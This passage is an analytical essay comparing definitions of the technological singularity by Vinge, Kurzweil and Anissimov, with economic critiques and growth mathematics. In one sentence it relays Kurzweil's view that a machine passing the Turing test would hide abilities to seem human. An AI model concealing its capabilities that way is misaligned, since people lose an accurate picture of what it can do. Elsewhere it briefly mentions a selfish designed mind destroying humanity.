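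Vinge also predicted that the human era would end shortly after the singularity. He considered extinction possible, but he also described gentler outcomes. Humans might become their own successors, and those who chose to stay as they were might be well treated. In 2010 Vinge suggested that later minds should welcome ordinary humans as an "all-purpose backup" in case of disaster. The end of the human era is probably best understood as the end of the time when humans are the most capable beings on Earth. On that reading, it follows almost directly from his definition of the singularity, at least if the greater minds are not themselves human.

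Vinge's claim that nobody can foresee what follows the singularity is more closely tied to his definition than the date is. He told *Wired* that this unpredictability was why he used the word "singularity", and in 2007 he compared people trying to imagine later events to a flatworm trying to imagine opera. Critics disputed the claim in a 1998 debate, and Vinge replied. But he consistently defines the event as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and treats the difficulty of seeing past it as a result, so someone could accept his account of the event and still think he exaggerated the difficulty.

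### Soft and hard takeoffs

In 1993 Vinge thought the singularity would probably happen faster than any earlier technical revolution, perhaps "in the blink of an eye", and might surprise even the researchers who set it off. Later he treated the speed as an open question, and distinguished an abrupt "hard takeoff" from a gradual "soft takeoff". He gave different figures in the 2003 additions to the essay, in his *Talk for USENIX'05* (April 2005), and in the talk of September 2005.

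| Occasion | Hard takeoff | Soft takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | A few hundred hours | Decades, perhaps more than a century |
| April 2005 | A few days or hours | Years |
| September 2005 | Perhaps less than 100 hours, without obvious precursors | Years, perhaps with debatable start and end points |

Vinge was willing to call a transition a singularity even if it lasted more than a century, which would make it no faster than the Industrial Revolution. His definition therefore cannot require speed. It cannot require a sharp boundary either. If people may reasonably disagree about when the transition began and ended, the singularity is a period of history that looks like a point only from far away.

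Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reports that Vinge thought a hard takeoff was the probable outcome, but the passage it quotes is more cautious. Vinge imagines a research group whose experiment finally works and transforms the world within hours. He then gives two grounds for "the possibility of hard takeoff". Malicious software can spread very quickly, as the Slammer worm did when it crossed the internet within minutes in 2003, and humans, when they arose, could change things orders of magnitude faster than other animals.

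Neither the Slammer worm nor the comparison between human progress and evolution supports a figure of a few hours very well. Slammer copied itself onto machines that already existed, which is much easier than inventing something or building a factory. Humans change the world quickly by the standards of evolution, but they still took many thousands of years to get from stone tools to cities. The comparison makes a large increase in speed plausible but doesn't establish how long the transition would last.

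Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff, because people would have time to plan and experiment. He compared a hard takeoff to a natural disaster. The worst version he could think of was an arms race between two nations, in which the equivalent of decades of spying took place in the last few hours and humans gave up all control. In September 2005 Vinge suggested that Intelligence Amplification might not slow the transition, but could help researchers keep up with events for longer and keep some control over them.

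A soft takeoff might also be hard to recognise. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested that the singularity could happen without anybody noticing. In his 2008 essay in *The Singularity*, Vinge agreed that this could happen if the greater mind consisted of humanity and its networks and databases together. There might be no single superhuman being, and people could keep arguing about whether the singularity had occurred. He thought Digital Gaia would be harder to deny, because the everyday world would have become obviously strange.

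## Kurzweil: a period of very rapid technological change

Vinge came to accept that a singularity might be spread over decades, and Ray Kurzweil makes duration part of the definition. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes "a future period" in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". Kurzweil calls this period neither utopian nor dystopian, and expects it to change everything from death to business models.

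Kurzweil defines the singularity as a period, so it needs no exact start date. Its defining feature is the pace of change, and the definition does not mention a greater-than-human mind. If ordinary human researchers could change the world fast enough and deeply enough, that would count, although the word "irreversibly" rules out a boom that later fades. Kurzweil also means something more personal by "human life" than Ulam did by "human affairs". He expects people to live as long as they want and to merge with their machines until the two are indistinguishable.

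The definition sets no threshold for the speed of change. Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, gives a rough standard: the singularity comes when "unenhanced human intelligence" can no longer follow technical progress. This standard depends on the observer, since people with enhanced minds might still keep up. It is also hard to apply. In one of the book's imaginary dialogues, a woman living in 2004 asks how she will know that the singularity is coming. Kurzweil jokes that she will have a million emails in her inbox, and she replies that it sounds as if they are nearly there.

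### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expects such a period because of a theory that he calls the law of accelerating returns. He presented it in a 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and then in a long essay, *the Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). He thinks that it holds for biological evolution as well as for technology. For technology, it works as follows:

1. People use the products of one stage to create the next. For example, engineers design new computers with software that runs on the old ones.
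2. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it. Computing was a handful of projects in the 1940s and an industry with revenue of over a trillion dollars a year by 2005. Kurzweil argues that this makes the rate of exponential growth itself rise.
3. Each particular method eventually reaches its limit. Its progress follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off.
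4. Another method takes over, and growth continues.

Kurzweil's best example is computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, with three-dimensional circuits taking over. On his figures, the speed that $1,000 could buy doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950 (26% growth a year), every two years from 1950 to 1966 (41%), and every year by 2001 (100%). He calls this "double" exponential growth. It is faster than exponential growth because the percentage rises, but speed is still finite at every date.

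The essay also contains a small mathematical model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a fixed sum buys. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. He next supposes that total spending on computers, N, also grows exponentially, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to N × V. The percentage growth rate of W now rises along with N, and the result is a double exponential. (Kurzweil makes a slip in solving this version. The formula he prints has an exponent that grows only with the square of time, although the one he fits to the data is a true double exponential.)

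The result depends heavily on the assumption that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power. If discoveries instead get harder, so that four times the computing power only doubles the rate of discovery, even the simple version of the model no longer gives exponential growth, and knowledge increases roughly with the square of time. The fourth step is also too weakly supported to count as a law. New computing technologies have replaced old ones each time a replacement was needed, but that does not show that the same will happen with every technology.

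In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation, and that this amount doubles about every sixteen months. He was right that such growth could continue, which many critics doubted in 2005. But he said in 2005 that the power of information technology was doubling about every year, which would have meant an increase of about 260,000 times in eighteen years. The two sets of figures may not measure quite the same thing. Taken at face value, they show that exponential growth continued but its rate fell, whereas the second step of the law predicts that the rate would rise.

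### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

Kurzweil applies the law to technology as a whole by estimating how often people change their basic methods of doing things, which he calls the rate of "paradigm shift". He thinks this rate doubles every decade and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000.

One can reproduce this figure by letting the rate jump once a decade. Count each year of the 1990s as one year of progress. Each year of the 1980s then counts as half a year, each year of the 1970s as a quarter, and so on. The whole twentieth century comes to 10 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or just under 20 years of progress, which is the figure Kurzweil gives in the book. (The 2001 essay has 25.) The same rule gives these results for the next century:

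| Decade | Progress per calendar year | Progress in the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 2000s | 2 years | 20 years |
| 2010s | 4 years | 40 years |
| 2020s | 8 years | 80 years |
| 2040s | 32 years | 320 years |
| 2090s | 1,024 years | 10,240 years |

The ten decades add up to 20,460 years of progress, about a thousand times as much as in the twentieth century. If the rate rises smoothly instead of in jumps, the total is about 14,800 years, so Kurzweil's "on the order of" is fair.

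Half of the progress in this calculation takes place in the 2090s, and less than 2% in the 2040s, when Kurzweil expects the singularity. The pace doubles in that decade, as it does in every other, so Kurzweil needs some further reason for his date.

Kurzweil also writes that people will make another twenty years of progress in the fourteen years to 2014, and then the same again in only seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, continues this sequence and argues that it quickly becomes absurd. It would if each interval were half as long as the one before, because infinitely many intervals would then fit before 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, the intervals shrink more slowly. The next two would be about four and a half and three and a half years, and the sequence would extend past any given date.

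A "year of progress" is harder to define, because anyone counting changes of method has to decide which ones are important enough to include.

### The dispute over the milestones

Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration before computers is a chart of major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. It plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. That interval is two billion years for the origin of life and fourteen years for the personal computer, which is followed by the web. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The events lie close to a straight line.

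Critics object that people choose the events, and know and care more about recent ones. Someone writing in 2005 will list the computer and the personal computer separately, but may reduce thousands of years of the Stone Age to a single entry. This bias alone can produce a straight line. Suppose a historian picks one event from 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000, one from 1,000 and one from 100. The gaps between them are 90,000, 9,000 and 900 years, which form a straight line on Kurzweil's scales, whatever the real pace of change was. A historian who did this in 1905 would have found events crowding towards 1905.

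Kurzweil replies that the line does not depend on his own selection. He combined fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend with more scatter. The physicist Theodore Modis had grouped similar entries into 28 clusters, which also showed the trend.

Combining fifteen lists is a good answer to the charge that Kurzweil picked events to suit his theory, but it does little to answer the charge that everybody favours the recent past. It removes individual quirks but not any bias the lists share, and all of them were compiled by modern people, who may favour recent events. The lists are also not fully independent. Two of the fifteen are Modis's own, and Kurzweil cites thirteen lists as the source for his chart of the 28 clusters. Modis later criticised Kurzweil's conclusion, arguing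 that growth of this kind follows an S-curve and levels off.

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, criticised the chart on different grounds in "The Singularity Is Always Near", an essay in The Technium. Kelly cited a version in which the blogger Kevin Drum had extended the line towards the present. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called this extension "utterly invalid". He explained that a straight line can be extended into the future only if the dates are on a linear scale, and that this chart shows only that evolution and technology have accelerated. He is right about the mathematics, but his title for the chart, "Countdown to Singularity", implies that it can predict a date, which his own explanation rules out.

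Acceleration over such long spans is still plausible. Kurzweil points out that 50,000 years ago, little changed in a thousand years, and few people would dispute this. But the lists do not establish that the rate of change doubles every ten years, or that it has followed one smooth curve since life began.

### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil gives separate dates for human-level AI and for the singularity. He has predicted since 1999 that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that people will not be able to tell it from a human in a text conversation. He has a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that he considers much harder than the usual ones. He also expects any machine that passes to be far better than people in most fields, so it would have to hide some of its abilities, such as solving any mathematics problem instantly, to seem human.

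Human-level machine intelligence might be enough for Vinge, but in the 2005 questions and answers Kurzweil calls it "just the precursor". He dates the singularity to 2045 because he expects the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was in 2005.

The calculation starts from an estimate that a computer needs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second to do what a human brain does. Matching ten billion brains would take 10²⁶. As Letters from Prometheus explains, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. A trillion dollars a year would pay for a billion such machines, each equal in computing power to the whole human race. The figure of a billion therefore depends on both how much the world spends on computers and how powerful they are.

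AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, finds it unclear why a singularity should happen at this threshold. The threshold might work as the latest date by which something disruptive should have happened. But Kurzweil predicts human-level machines for 2029, and AI Impacts sees no clear reason why the developments he expects in the early 2030s would not already be profoundly transformative. The objection is strong because the definition concerns changes in human life, while the threshold concerns only the amount of hardware. Kurzweil himself says hardware is necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence. In 2005 he expected scientists to supply the software by working out how the brain operates, with effective models of all its regions by the mid-2020s.

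Kurzweil later described the threshold differently. In a statement quoted in *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*, he says that in 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with the intelligence they have created. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, quotes the same prediction. His earlier description compared the output of a year's computer production with all the people alive in 2005, while this one refers to an increase in the intelligence of people who have merged with machines.

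In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil keeps both dates but makes the merger central to his definition. He now defines the singularity as an "event" in which people connect their brains to "virtual neurons in the cloud", greatly expanding their intelligence and consciousness. When these connections first arrive in the 2030s, he expects the non-biological parts of people's minds to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological parts. By 2045 he expects minds to have grown "many millions-fold", well short of a billion-fold. He still bases these predictions on the law of accelerating returns, but he now treats the pace of change as the cause of the singularity, whereas in 2005 it was part of the definition. He also writes that if people fail to meet the scientific, ethical and political challenges, "our very survival is in question".

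Kurzweil rates 86% of his own 147 predictions since the 1990s as accurate. His forecasts about computers have done much better than those about medicine. Many people found his prediction of a human-level machine by 2029 outlandish when he first made it, but it seems far less so now. He also wrote in 2001 that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, and in 2005 that biotechnology could overcome most major diseases during the 2010s. Neither happened. His definition requires a deep change in human life, so these failures weigh against it more than the successes in computing support it.

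### From cheaper computers to a different life

Other critics have made the same point about the gap between computing and other fields. In *The Singularity Cult*, the science journalist John Horgan (2025) recalls a 2008 debate in which Kurzweil showed slides of accelerating technologies. Horgan responded by citing cancer, schizophrenia and the question of how brains make minds, problems on which he thought science had made little or no progress. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil sees exponential curves everywhere.

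The economist John Quiggin developed this complaint into an argument about whether and how cheap computing could transform the economy. In *Singularity draft review* (2005), he observed that his copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to reach Australia, about as long as a steamship would have taken in his great-grandfather's day. Communications had improved enormously over the same period, but Quiggin thought technological progress outside computing had "slowed to a crawl", and only the appeal to Moore's law seemed to him worth taking seriously.

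If computing power doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in twenty. Quiggin saw two possible outcomes. Computers might keep doing mostly what they already do, at almost no cost, in which case their contribution to economic growth would shrink towards zero, however impressive the machines became. Or digital technology might take over one activity after another, and each would then improve as fast as computing. This had already happened in communications, where the rate of technical progress rose from 4 or 5% a year to about 70% around 1990.

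The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, a measure of how strongly people respond to a lower price. Suppose the price halves. If the elasticity is above one, people might buy three times as much computing, so they spend 50% more on it and its share of the economy rises. If the elasticity is below one, they might buy only one and a half times as much, so they spend 25% less and its share falls. Quiggin calls the situation a knife-edge, because the economy can continue on its familiar path of about 3% growth only if the elasticity stays very close to one. In 2005 he judged it to be a bit above one. He was not convinced that the singularity was near, but he would not rule out a period of unprecedented growth.

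Quiggin republished the review in October 2026, in *The Singularity has been postponed*, after he was surprised to find that, 21 years earlier, he had already worked out the analysis he wanted. He thought Kurzweil's book had anticipated nearly all the recent claims about AI. His subtitle, "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", is a joke about a date that keeps receding, but Kurzweil's own dates have not receded. His predicted singularity was forty years away when he published the book and nineteen years away by late 2026.

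In November Quiggin posted the review again and applied it to the AI boom. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026) contrasts a future in which superintelligent agents allow AI to take over the economy with one in which AI radically changes some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leaves others much as they were. He found the second "a bit more plausible" for the moment, but thought nobody could be sure.

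Kurzweil's computing curves show that computation gets cheaper, but as Quiggin points out, the singularity also requires people to find ways of using it in most of what they do. Kurzweil answers that everything important will eventually become an information technology, with small machines assembling cheap raw materials into almost any product. He expected these machines in the 2020s. If they arrive, the elasticity will probably be far above one. Without something like them, computing could continue to improve at its old rate while much of human life stayed the same.

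### Keeping the word without the infinity

Kurzweil has always acknowledged that an exponential curve never reaches infinity. In the 2001 essay he defines the singularity as change so rapid that it "represents a rupture in the fabric of human history", but he also writes that mathematically there is no rupture. By 2005 he was saying that history will "appear" to rupture, at least to people who have not enhanced themselves.

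He also wrote in 2005 that progress was reaching the "knee of the curve", where it would turn explosive. But an exponential curve has no knee. It seems to bend sharply on any graph, but where it bends depends on the scale. This makes the knee hard to date, as Kurzweil's own statements show. In 2024 he wrote that the curve had entered its "sharply steepening part" in the early 2020s.

In his 2006 reply to Kelly, Kurzweil concedes that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" and offers a better defence. Only a few thousand scientists cared when the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, but its later growth from 10 million to 80 million changed the world, even though the curve had exactly the same shape. A smooth trend can therefore have sudden effects once it is large compared with the society around it. This explains how a period of transformation could arise without a break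 in the curve, but not when it would start.

In the same reply, Kurzweil says he keeps the word because it refers to the event horizon of a black hole, not to a point of infinity. In 2024 he likewise says that the metaphor "captures our inability to comprehend" such a great change with present human intelligence. He defines the singularity by the speed and depth of change but justifies its name by the limits of human understanding. These differ, since a very fast change could still be easy to understand.

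Kurzweil treats this horizon as much easier to see past than Vinge does. Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, recounts that in Vinge's fiction, people trying to reconstruct the disappearance of civilisation find that innovations had been taking months and then days, and that the record then stops. Vinge's characters call this the place where "extrapolation breaks down". Kurzweil continues extrapolating, predicting that by 2059 one cent will buy as much computing power as all human brains combined, and that by the end of the century the non-biological part of human intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human minds. He expects it to then spread through the universe at close to the speed of light, or faster if physics permits.

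Kurzweil thinks the trend in technological change continues through the singularity without a break. He compares inventions to molecules in a gas, which are individually unpredictable even though physicists can predict how the gas as a whole will behave. He also expects later minds to come from humans and remain partly human, so that people will adapt to the new world as it arrives. He thinks people can reason about that world in advance, just as they reason about black holes without having been inside one.

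The comparison with a gas gives some support to forecasts of how much computing a dollar will buy, but much less to forecasts of what far more intelligent beings would choose to do, such as filling the universe with computers. When Kurzweil wrote his first book in the 1980s, he found it hard to predict what would follow machines of greater-than-human intelligence, but he later decided that he could. In 2024 he was more cautious again, writing that "we cannot say with confidence" what life will be like after the singularity.

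## Anissimov: greater-than-human intelligence without the other predictions

Kurzweil popularized the word "singularity", and some people who had used it earlier thought he had changed its meaning. Michael Anissimov, who wrote the blog *Accelerating Future*, wanted the word to refer only to greater-than-human intelligence, not to futurists' other predictions.

Anissimov was not hostile to those other predictions. Danaylov, introducing the June 2010 interview, lists him as a former consultant to the Methuselah Foundation, which supports research on ageing, to the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology and to Kurzweil's company. He also raised money for the Lifeboat Foundation, a charity concerned with threats to human survival. In the interview he discussed his belief that the singularity was the biggest challenge facing humanity, which gave him good reason to care whether the public heard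 a warning about one event or a slogan for progress.

Anissimov's employer, the Singularity Institute, had been quarreling with Kurzweil for several years. In June 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow there, sent a mailing list a message titled *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, in which he reported two remarks that had baffled him. Kurzweil had predicted superhuman AI for 2029 but did not expect the singularity to start tearing "the fabric of human understanding" before 2040. When Yudkowsky asked why machines thinking a million times faster than people would not speed up technology, Kurzweil replied that this was another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course.

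Yudkowsky concluded that in Kurzweil's picture, technology produces superhuman minds but they do not change its pace. Kurzweil's singularity would then be only "the ordinary progress of technology", whereas Vinge and the institute used the word for the events that grow out of superhuman intelligence. Kurzweil's reply makes more sense if each improvement in computers is harder to find than the last, because engineers would then need faster minds just to maintain the old rate of progress. But the growing difficulty would have to cancel a millionfold gain in speed almost exactly, and nothing in Yudkowsky's account of the exchange explains why it would.

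### Singularity University

In February 2009 a much more visible organization took up the word. Kurzweil and the space entrepreneur Peter Diamandis announced Singularity University, a school on a NASA campus in Silicon Valley with Google as a sponsor. NASA (2009) listed ten fields of study, including biotechnology, nanotechnology, energy, law and finance, with one field combining artificial intelligence, robotics and cognitive computing. According to the press release in SpaceRef's *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus* (2009), the school would prepare leaders to address "humanity's grand challenges" with "exponentially accelerating" technologies. The release does not mention greater-than-human intelligence.

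Readers of the *Financial Times* could have taken either meaning from Gelles's (2009) report on the school's launch. Gelles wrote that the school would prepare scientists for an era of machines cleverer than people, but defined the singularity as "a theorised period of rapid technological progress".

The school later adopted a much broader definition. On its help pages, Singularity University defines "a singularity" as "any technological breakthrough, past or future", with far-reaching consequences that people cannot fully understand when it occurs, and acknowledges that this differs from Kurzweil's definition. By this standard there have already been many singularities, including the printing press, whose first users could not have foreseen the Reformation, and the car, whose first drivers did not foresee suburbs. In 2026, Singularity University's *Education for exponential times* describes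 the business, which now often drops "University" from its name, as "executive education for leaders", with courses that include three days on biotechnology.

### What Anissimov kept and what he left out

Anissimov gave his definition in a post titled "Why Confuse or Dilute a Perfectly Good Concept". The original post is hard to find, and its wording here comes from Danaylov, who quotes a passage without giving its date. Anissimov writes that the original definition "centers on the idea of a greater-than-human intelligence accelerating progress". He then lists what it does not include:

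- life extension
- biotechnology "in general"
- nanotechnology "in general"
- human-driven progress
- flying cars and "other generalized future hype"

Anissimov's most important exclusion is human-driven progress. Kurzweil might count a transformation that human researchers brought about alone as a singularity, but Anissimov, like Vinge, would not.

Anissimov had explained why he excluded life extension in an earlier post, which Fight Aging!'s *Radical Life Extension and the Singularity* (2007) quotes. He thought it very plausible that people would live to 200 or 300, and expected to see this himself, but he thought life extension had "very little, if anything, to do with the Singularity". He compared the two to house mice and raccoons, which people associate only because both live where there are many humans. Technological progress might likewise produce both very long lives and superhuman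 minds without either being part of the other. Fight Aging! campaigns for longer lives, yet agreed with him and called the definition in terms of intelligence "older" and "more useful". The post shows that Anissimov had been making this complaint for more than a year before Singularity University opened.

Soon after the 2009 announcement, Anissimov gave a fuller argument in a post that is also available mainly through quotation, in Futurismic's *The three schools of Singularitarianism*. He complained that competing interpretations had left the word "singularity" without useful meaning. He described superintelligence as a "discrete technological milestone" that would have a huge impact "no matter what the rest of technology is doing". He judged each technology mainly by whether it would help to create superintelligence and whether the result would be friendly to people, and called the rest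 "just decoration".

Someone can accept Anissimov's account of what the singularity would be without accepting that progress as a whole has been accelerating, which Kurzweil tried to show with his disputed charts of milestones. If medicine, transport and energy made no progress for fifty years, and one laboratory then built a mind far more capable than any human's, that mind would be just as important as if it had followed decades of rapid progress.

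Anissimov's argument is about what superintelligence would do if it arrived, but the pace of other technology still affects whether and when it arrives. Vinge's prediction relied on decades of improvement in computer hardware. If that improvement had stopped in 1993, there would have been much less reason to expect a superhuman machine by 2030.

Anissimov's idea of the singularity leaves open whether the outcome is good or bad. He thought people were wrong to assume that they would be subjugated if they were no longer the main influence on the world, and he blamed this assumption on thousands of years of tribes killing one another. A designed mind need not have that kind of psychology. If someone built a similarly selfish one, he thought it would probably destroy humanity "before we even knew what happened".

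### Whether the definition is the original one

Anissimov called his definition the original, but Ulam's sentence, the oldest known use of "singularity" for technology, predates Vinge's writing on the subject and does not mention greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge read the sentence as describing "normal progress", which is very close to the human-driven progress that Anissimov excludes, so Anissimov's definition rules out Ulam's use of the word.

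His claim fits Vinge much better, since Vinge turned a passing remark into a subject of debate. Vinge kept the same central idea for decades. In a 2003 interview with the writer Jayme Lynn Blaschke, he said that creating beings smarter than humans was "qualitatively different from other technical advances". In 2008 he told Orban that the singularity was essentially "making or becoming things that are smarter than humans", and that without this, progress would probably not become too fast for people to understand. Roland Berger's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018) gives his definition as "the rise, via technology, of superhuman intelligence".

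Anissimov's wording is selective, though, even as a summary of Vinge. Vinge's 1983 passage introducing the word was about the limit to human understanding, not faster progress, which became prominent in his 1993 essay. Anissimov's sentence includes the acceleration but omits the limit, so it is closer to the 1993 argument than to the first definition.

### Whether progress has to accelerate

It is unclear whether Anissimov meant acceleration to be part of the definition. "A greater-than-human intelligence accelerating progress" could describe two conditions, a new kind of mind and a faster pace of progress, or one event and its expected effect.

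The difference matters if greater-than-human intelligence arrives without accelerating progress. Engineers might build a mind superior to any human's, but its owners might confine it to proving theorems and never use the results. Or it might work on medicine, but each new drug might still need ten years of trials. Both cases count as singularities if greater-than-human intelligence is enough, but not yet if acceleration is also required.

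The 2009 post supports the second reading because Anissimov treats the creation of superintelligence as the decisive event. Danaylov also notes that an earlier article of his defined the singularity simply as transhuman intelligence, meaning intelligence beyond the human level. The phrase "centers on the idea of" is looser than a strict definition. It seems best to treat acceleration as an effect Anissimov expected, although the wording about dilution could support the other view.

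The two posts are compatible, because progress could be slow before a superhuman mind exists and fast afterwards. In 2009 Anissimov was writing mainly about how other technology behaves independently of superintelligence, and in the definition about what a superhuman mind would do to progress. Still, the word "accelerating" could lead readers to confuse his view with Kurzweil's. Danaylov places Anissimov partly in the school of thought that emphasises accelerating change, whereas Futurismic reports that he felt closer to the other two schools.

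### Biotechnology and enhanced humans

Vinge included biological improvement of the human intellect among his routes to the singularity, so excluding biotechnology might seem to exclude that route. His slides for a September 2005 talk still listed bioscience research as a possible way to amplify intelligence.

The words "in general" probably resolve the conflict, because they exclude biotechnology and nanotechnology as whole fields but allow particular inventions within them. A drought-resistant crop and a cure for diabetes are biotechnology, but neither creates a greater mind. A genetic change that made children far more intelligent than any human in history would do so, and it would meet Anissimov's 2009 test because it would contribute directly to superintelligence. Similarly, nanotechnology would matter if it made much better computers possible, but not if it only made stronger materials.

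"No human-driven progress" is harder to reconcile with Vinge, because in several of his routes the greater minds are partly or wholly human. If enhanced people speed up science, humans are in one sense still driving it. Anissimov's definition covers this case only if "human" means an unenhanced person. He may well have meant that, since Vinge makes a similar comparison with "present-day humans", but the quoted passage does not make this clear.

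### The objection to fixed meanings

In October 2013, a writer using the name Singularity Utopia replied to Anissimov's appeal to "original documents" in *Singularity Defined and Refined*. The reply points out that "awful" once meant full of awe, and that "egregious" once described someone who stood out for good reasons. It argues that people refine words after inventing them, that new concepts need more refinement than old ones, and that nobody should therefore have the authority to permanently fix the meaning of "singularity".

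This is a strong objection to relying on age alone. An early definition can be muddled, and later writers can improve it. Here the earliest documents give different definitions, so returning to them would not settle the matter. Usage has also broadened. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction now defines the singularity first as the point at which technological innovation "radically transforms society", then gives AI outpacing human intelligence as an especially common case.

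But Singularity Utopia also complains about the effects of broadening the definition. The article reports that Singularity University described the singularity as merely "dramatic technological change", and that the writer often met people who thought it had already happened. Under that description, they could reasonably cite the iPhone as evidence. The article's own proposal has a different problem because it defines the singularity as an intelligence explosion that creates utopia. An explosion that ended in disaster would not count, so nobody could use the word to ask whether a singularity would be good or bad.

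Anissimov's best defence of his definition is that a word for all fast change no longer names a distinct event. If the printing press and the smartphone were both singularities, people cannot usefully ask when "the" singularity will come. Under his definition, they can ask when the first greater-than-human mind will exist, what it might do and how to make it safe. This defence does not depend on which definition came first.

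Anissimov's event needs its own name, but that name does not have to be "singularity". *Against The Singularity* accepts the idea of an intelligence explosion and remarks that it "already has a perfectly good name". "Intelligence explosion" does not quite fit Anissimov's event, since one superhuman mind might appear without designing a better one. "Superintelligence", the word he used in 2009, fits well.

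The Singularity Institute eventually took much the same view. *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, an appeal to its supporters, conceded that "singularity" often meant an intelligence explosion in technical writing, but argued that this was not a strong reason to keep the word if it was driving away people the institute wanted to reach. The suggestions included the Center for AI Safety and the I.J. Good Institute.

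In December 2012 Singularity University bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion. In January 2013 it announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2013). According to *The Singularity Wars*, the sale covered the whole "Singularity" brand, and graduates of the university had begun to use the word as the name of a school, saying "I was at Singularity last week".

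## Whether accelerating change leads to a break

Anissimov's definition does not require technology to have been speeding up beforehand. Nor does acceleration alone show that history must be heading for a break, although many people reason that way. A quantity can grow faster every year forever and still be finite on every date. Whether it ever becomes infinite depends on how strongly its growth feeds back on itself.

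### Growth with and without an infinity

Let x be any quantity that helps produce more of itself, such as knowledge or machine intelligence. The simplest rule for its growth is dx/dt = kx, which means x grows each year by a fixed fraction k of its current size. The solution is x = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting amount. This is exponential growth, and x is finite at every value of t.

Now suppose that growth is hyperbolic, with dx/dt = kx². The percentage growth rate is kx instead of k, so it doubles whenever x doubles. The solution is x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t). The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kx₀), and x becomes infinite on that date.

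If x₀ = 1 and k = 0.02 a year, both quantities start out growing at 2% a year:

| Years | dx/dt = kx | dx/dt = kx² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite |

The exponential and hyperbolic quantities both accelerate the whole time. The exponential one doubles every 35 years, while the hyperbolic one takes 25 years to double, then another 12½, then another 6¼, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. After ten years they still differ by only about 2%, so someone with ten years of rough data could not tell them apart.

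Much weaker feedback than this also produces an infinity. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* discusses a rule from economics, dX/dt = gX^φ, in which the exponent φ measures how much existing knowledge helps people produce more. Growth is exponential if φ is exactly 1. If φ is higher, X reaches infinity at a finite date, and if φ is lower, the percentage growth rate falls over time. Starting from X = 1 with g = 0.02, X reaches 2.6, 2.7 and 2.9 after 50 years for φ = 0.9, 1 and 1.1. After 500 years, it reaches about 1,000, about 22,000 and infinity.

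Sandberg observes that economists usually choose equations that rule out an explosion because they consider infinite knowledge impossible. He thinks this is a mistake, because an equation can describe the present and near future well even if it must fail later. Something will always prevent growth from reaching infinity. For example, a civilisation spreading at the speed of light reaches a volume of space that grows only with the cube of time, so even exponential growth in its use of resources must eventually stop.

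In his post for Princeton CITP, Felten argued that virtually nothing in nature or human life grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment that almost every measure of human output has done so over the long run. The world's population once grew by 0.001% a year, later by 0.01%, then by 0.1% and then by 1%. Christiano agreed that growth rates cannot keep rising forever, but he thought most people would call it a singularity if they could reach 10% or 100% a year before meeting a limit. This seems right, and it means that whether growth ever becomes infinite matters much less than Felten suggested.

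### Yudkowsky's shrinking doubling times

Yudkowsky applied the same mathematics to AI in a 1996 article, "Staring into the Singularity". He supposed that computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and that machines as able as humans take over the work. After two years, the machines think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. As in the earlier example about Vinge's argument, the intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + …), by which time the machines' speed is infinite. Their speed after t years lies on the hyperbolic curve 4/(4 − t). The philosopher David Chalmers quotes the article in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers, 2010), a paper that set out the case for a singularity for academic readers. He traces the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985.

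The result depends on each doubling taking the same amount of work. If each takes twice as much work as the last, the machines need two years every time, and growth is only exponential. If each takes one and a half times as much, the intervals still shrink, but the total is eight years instead of four.

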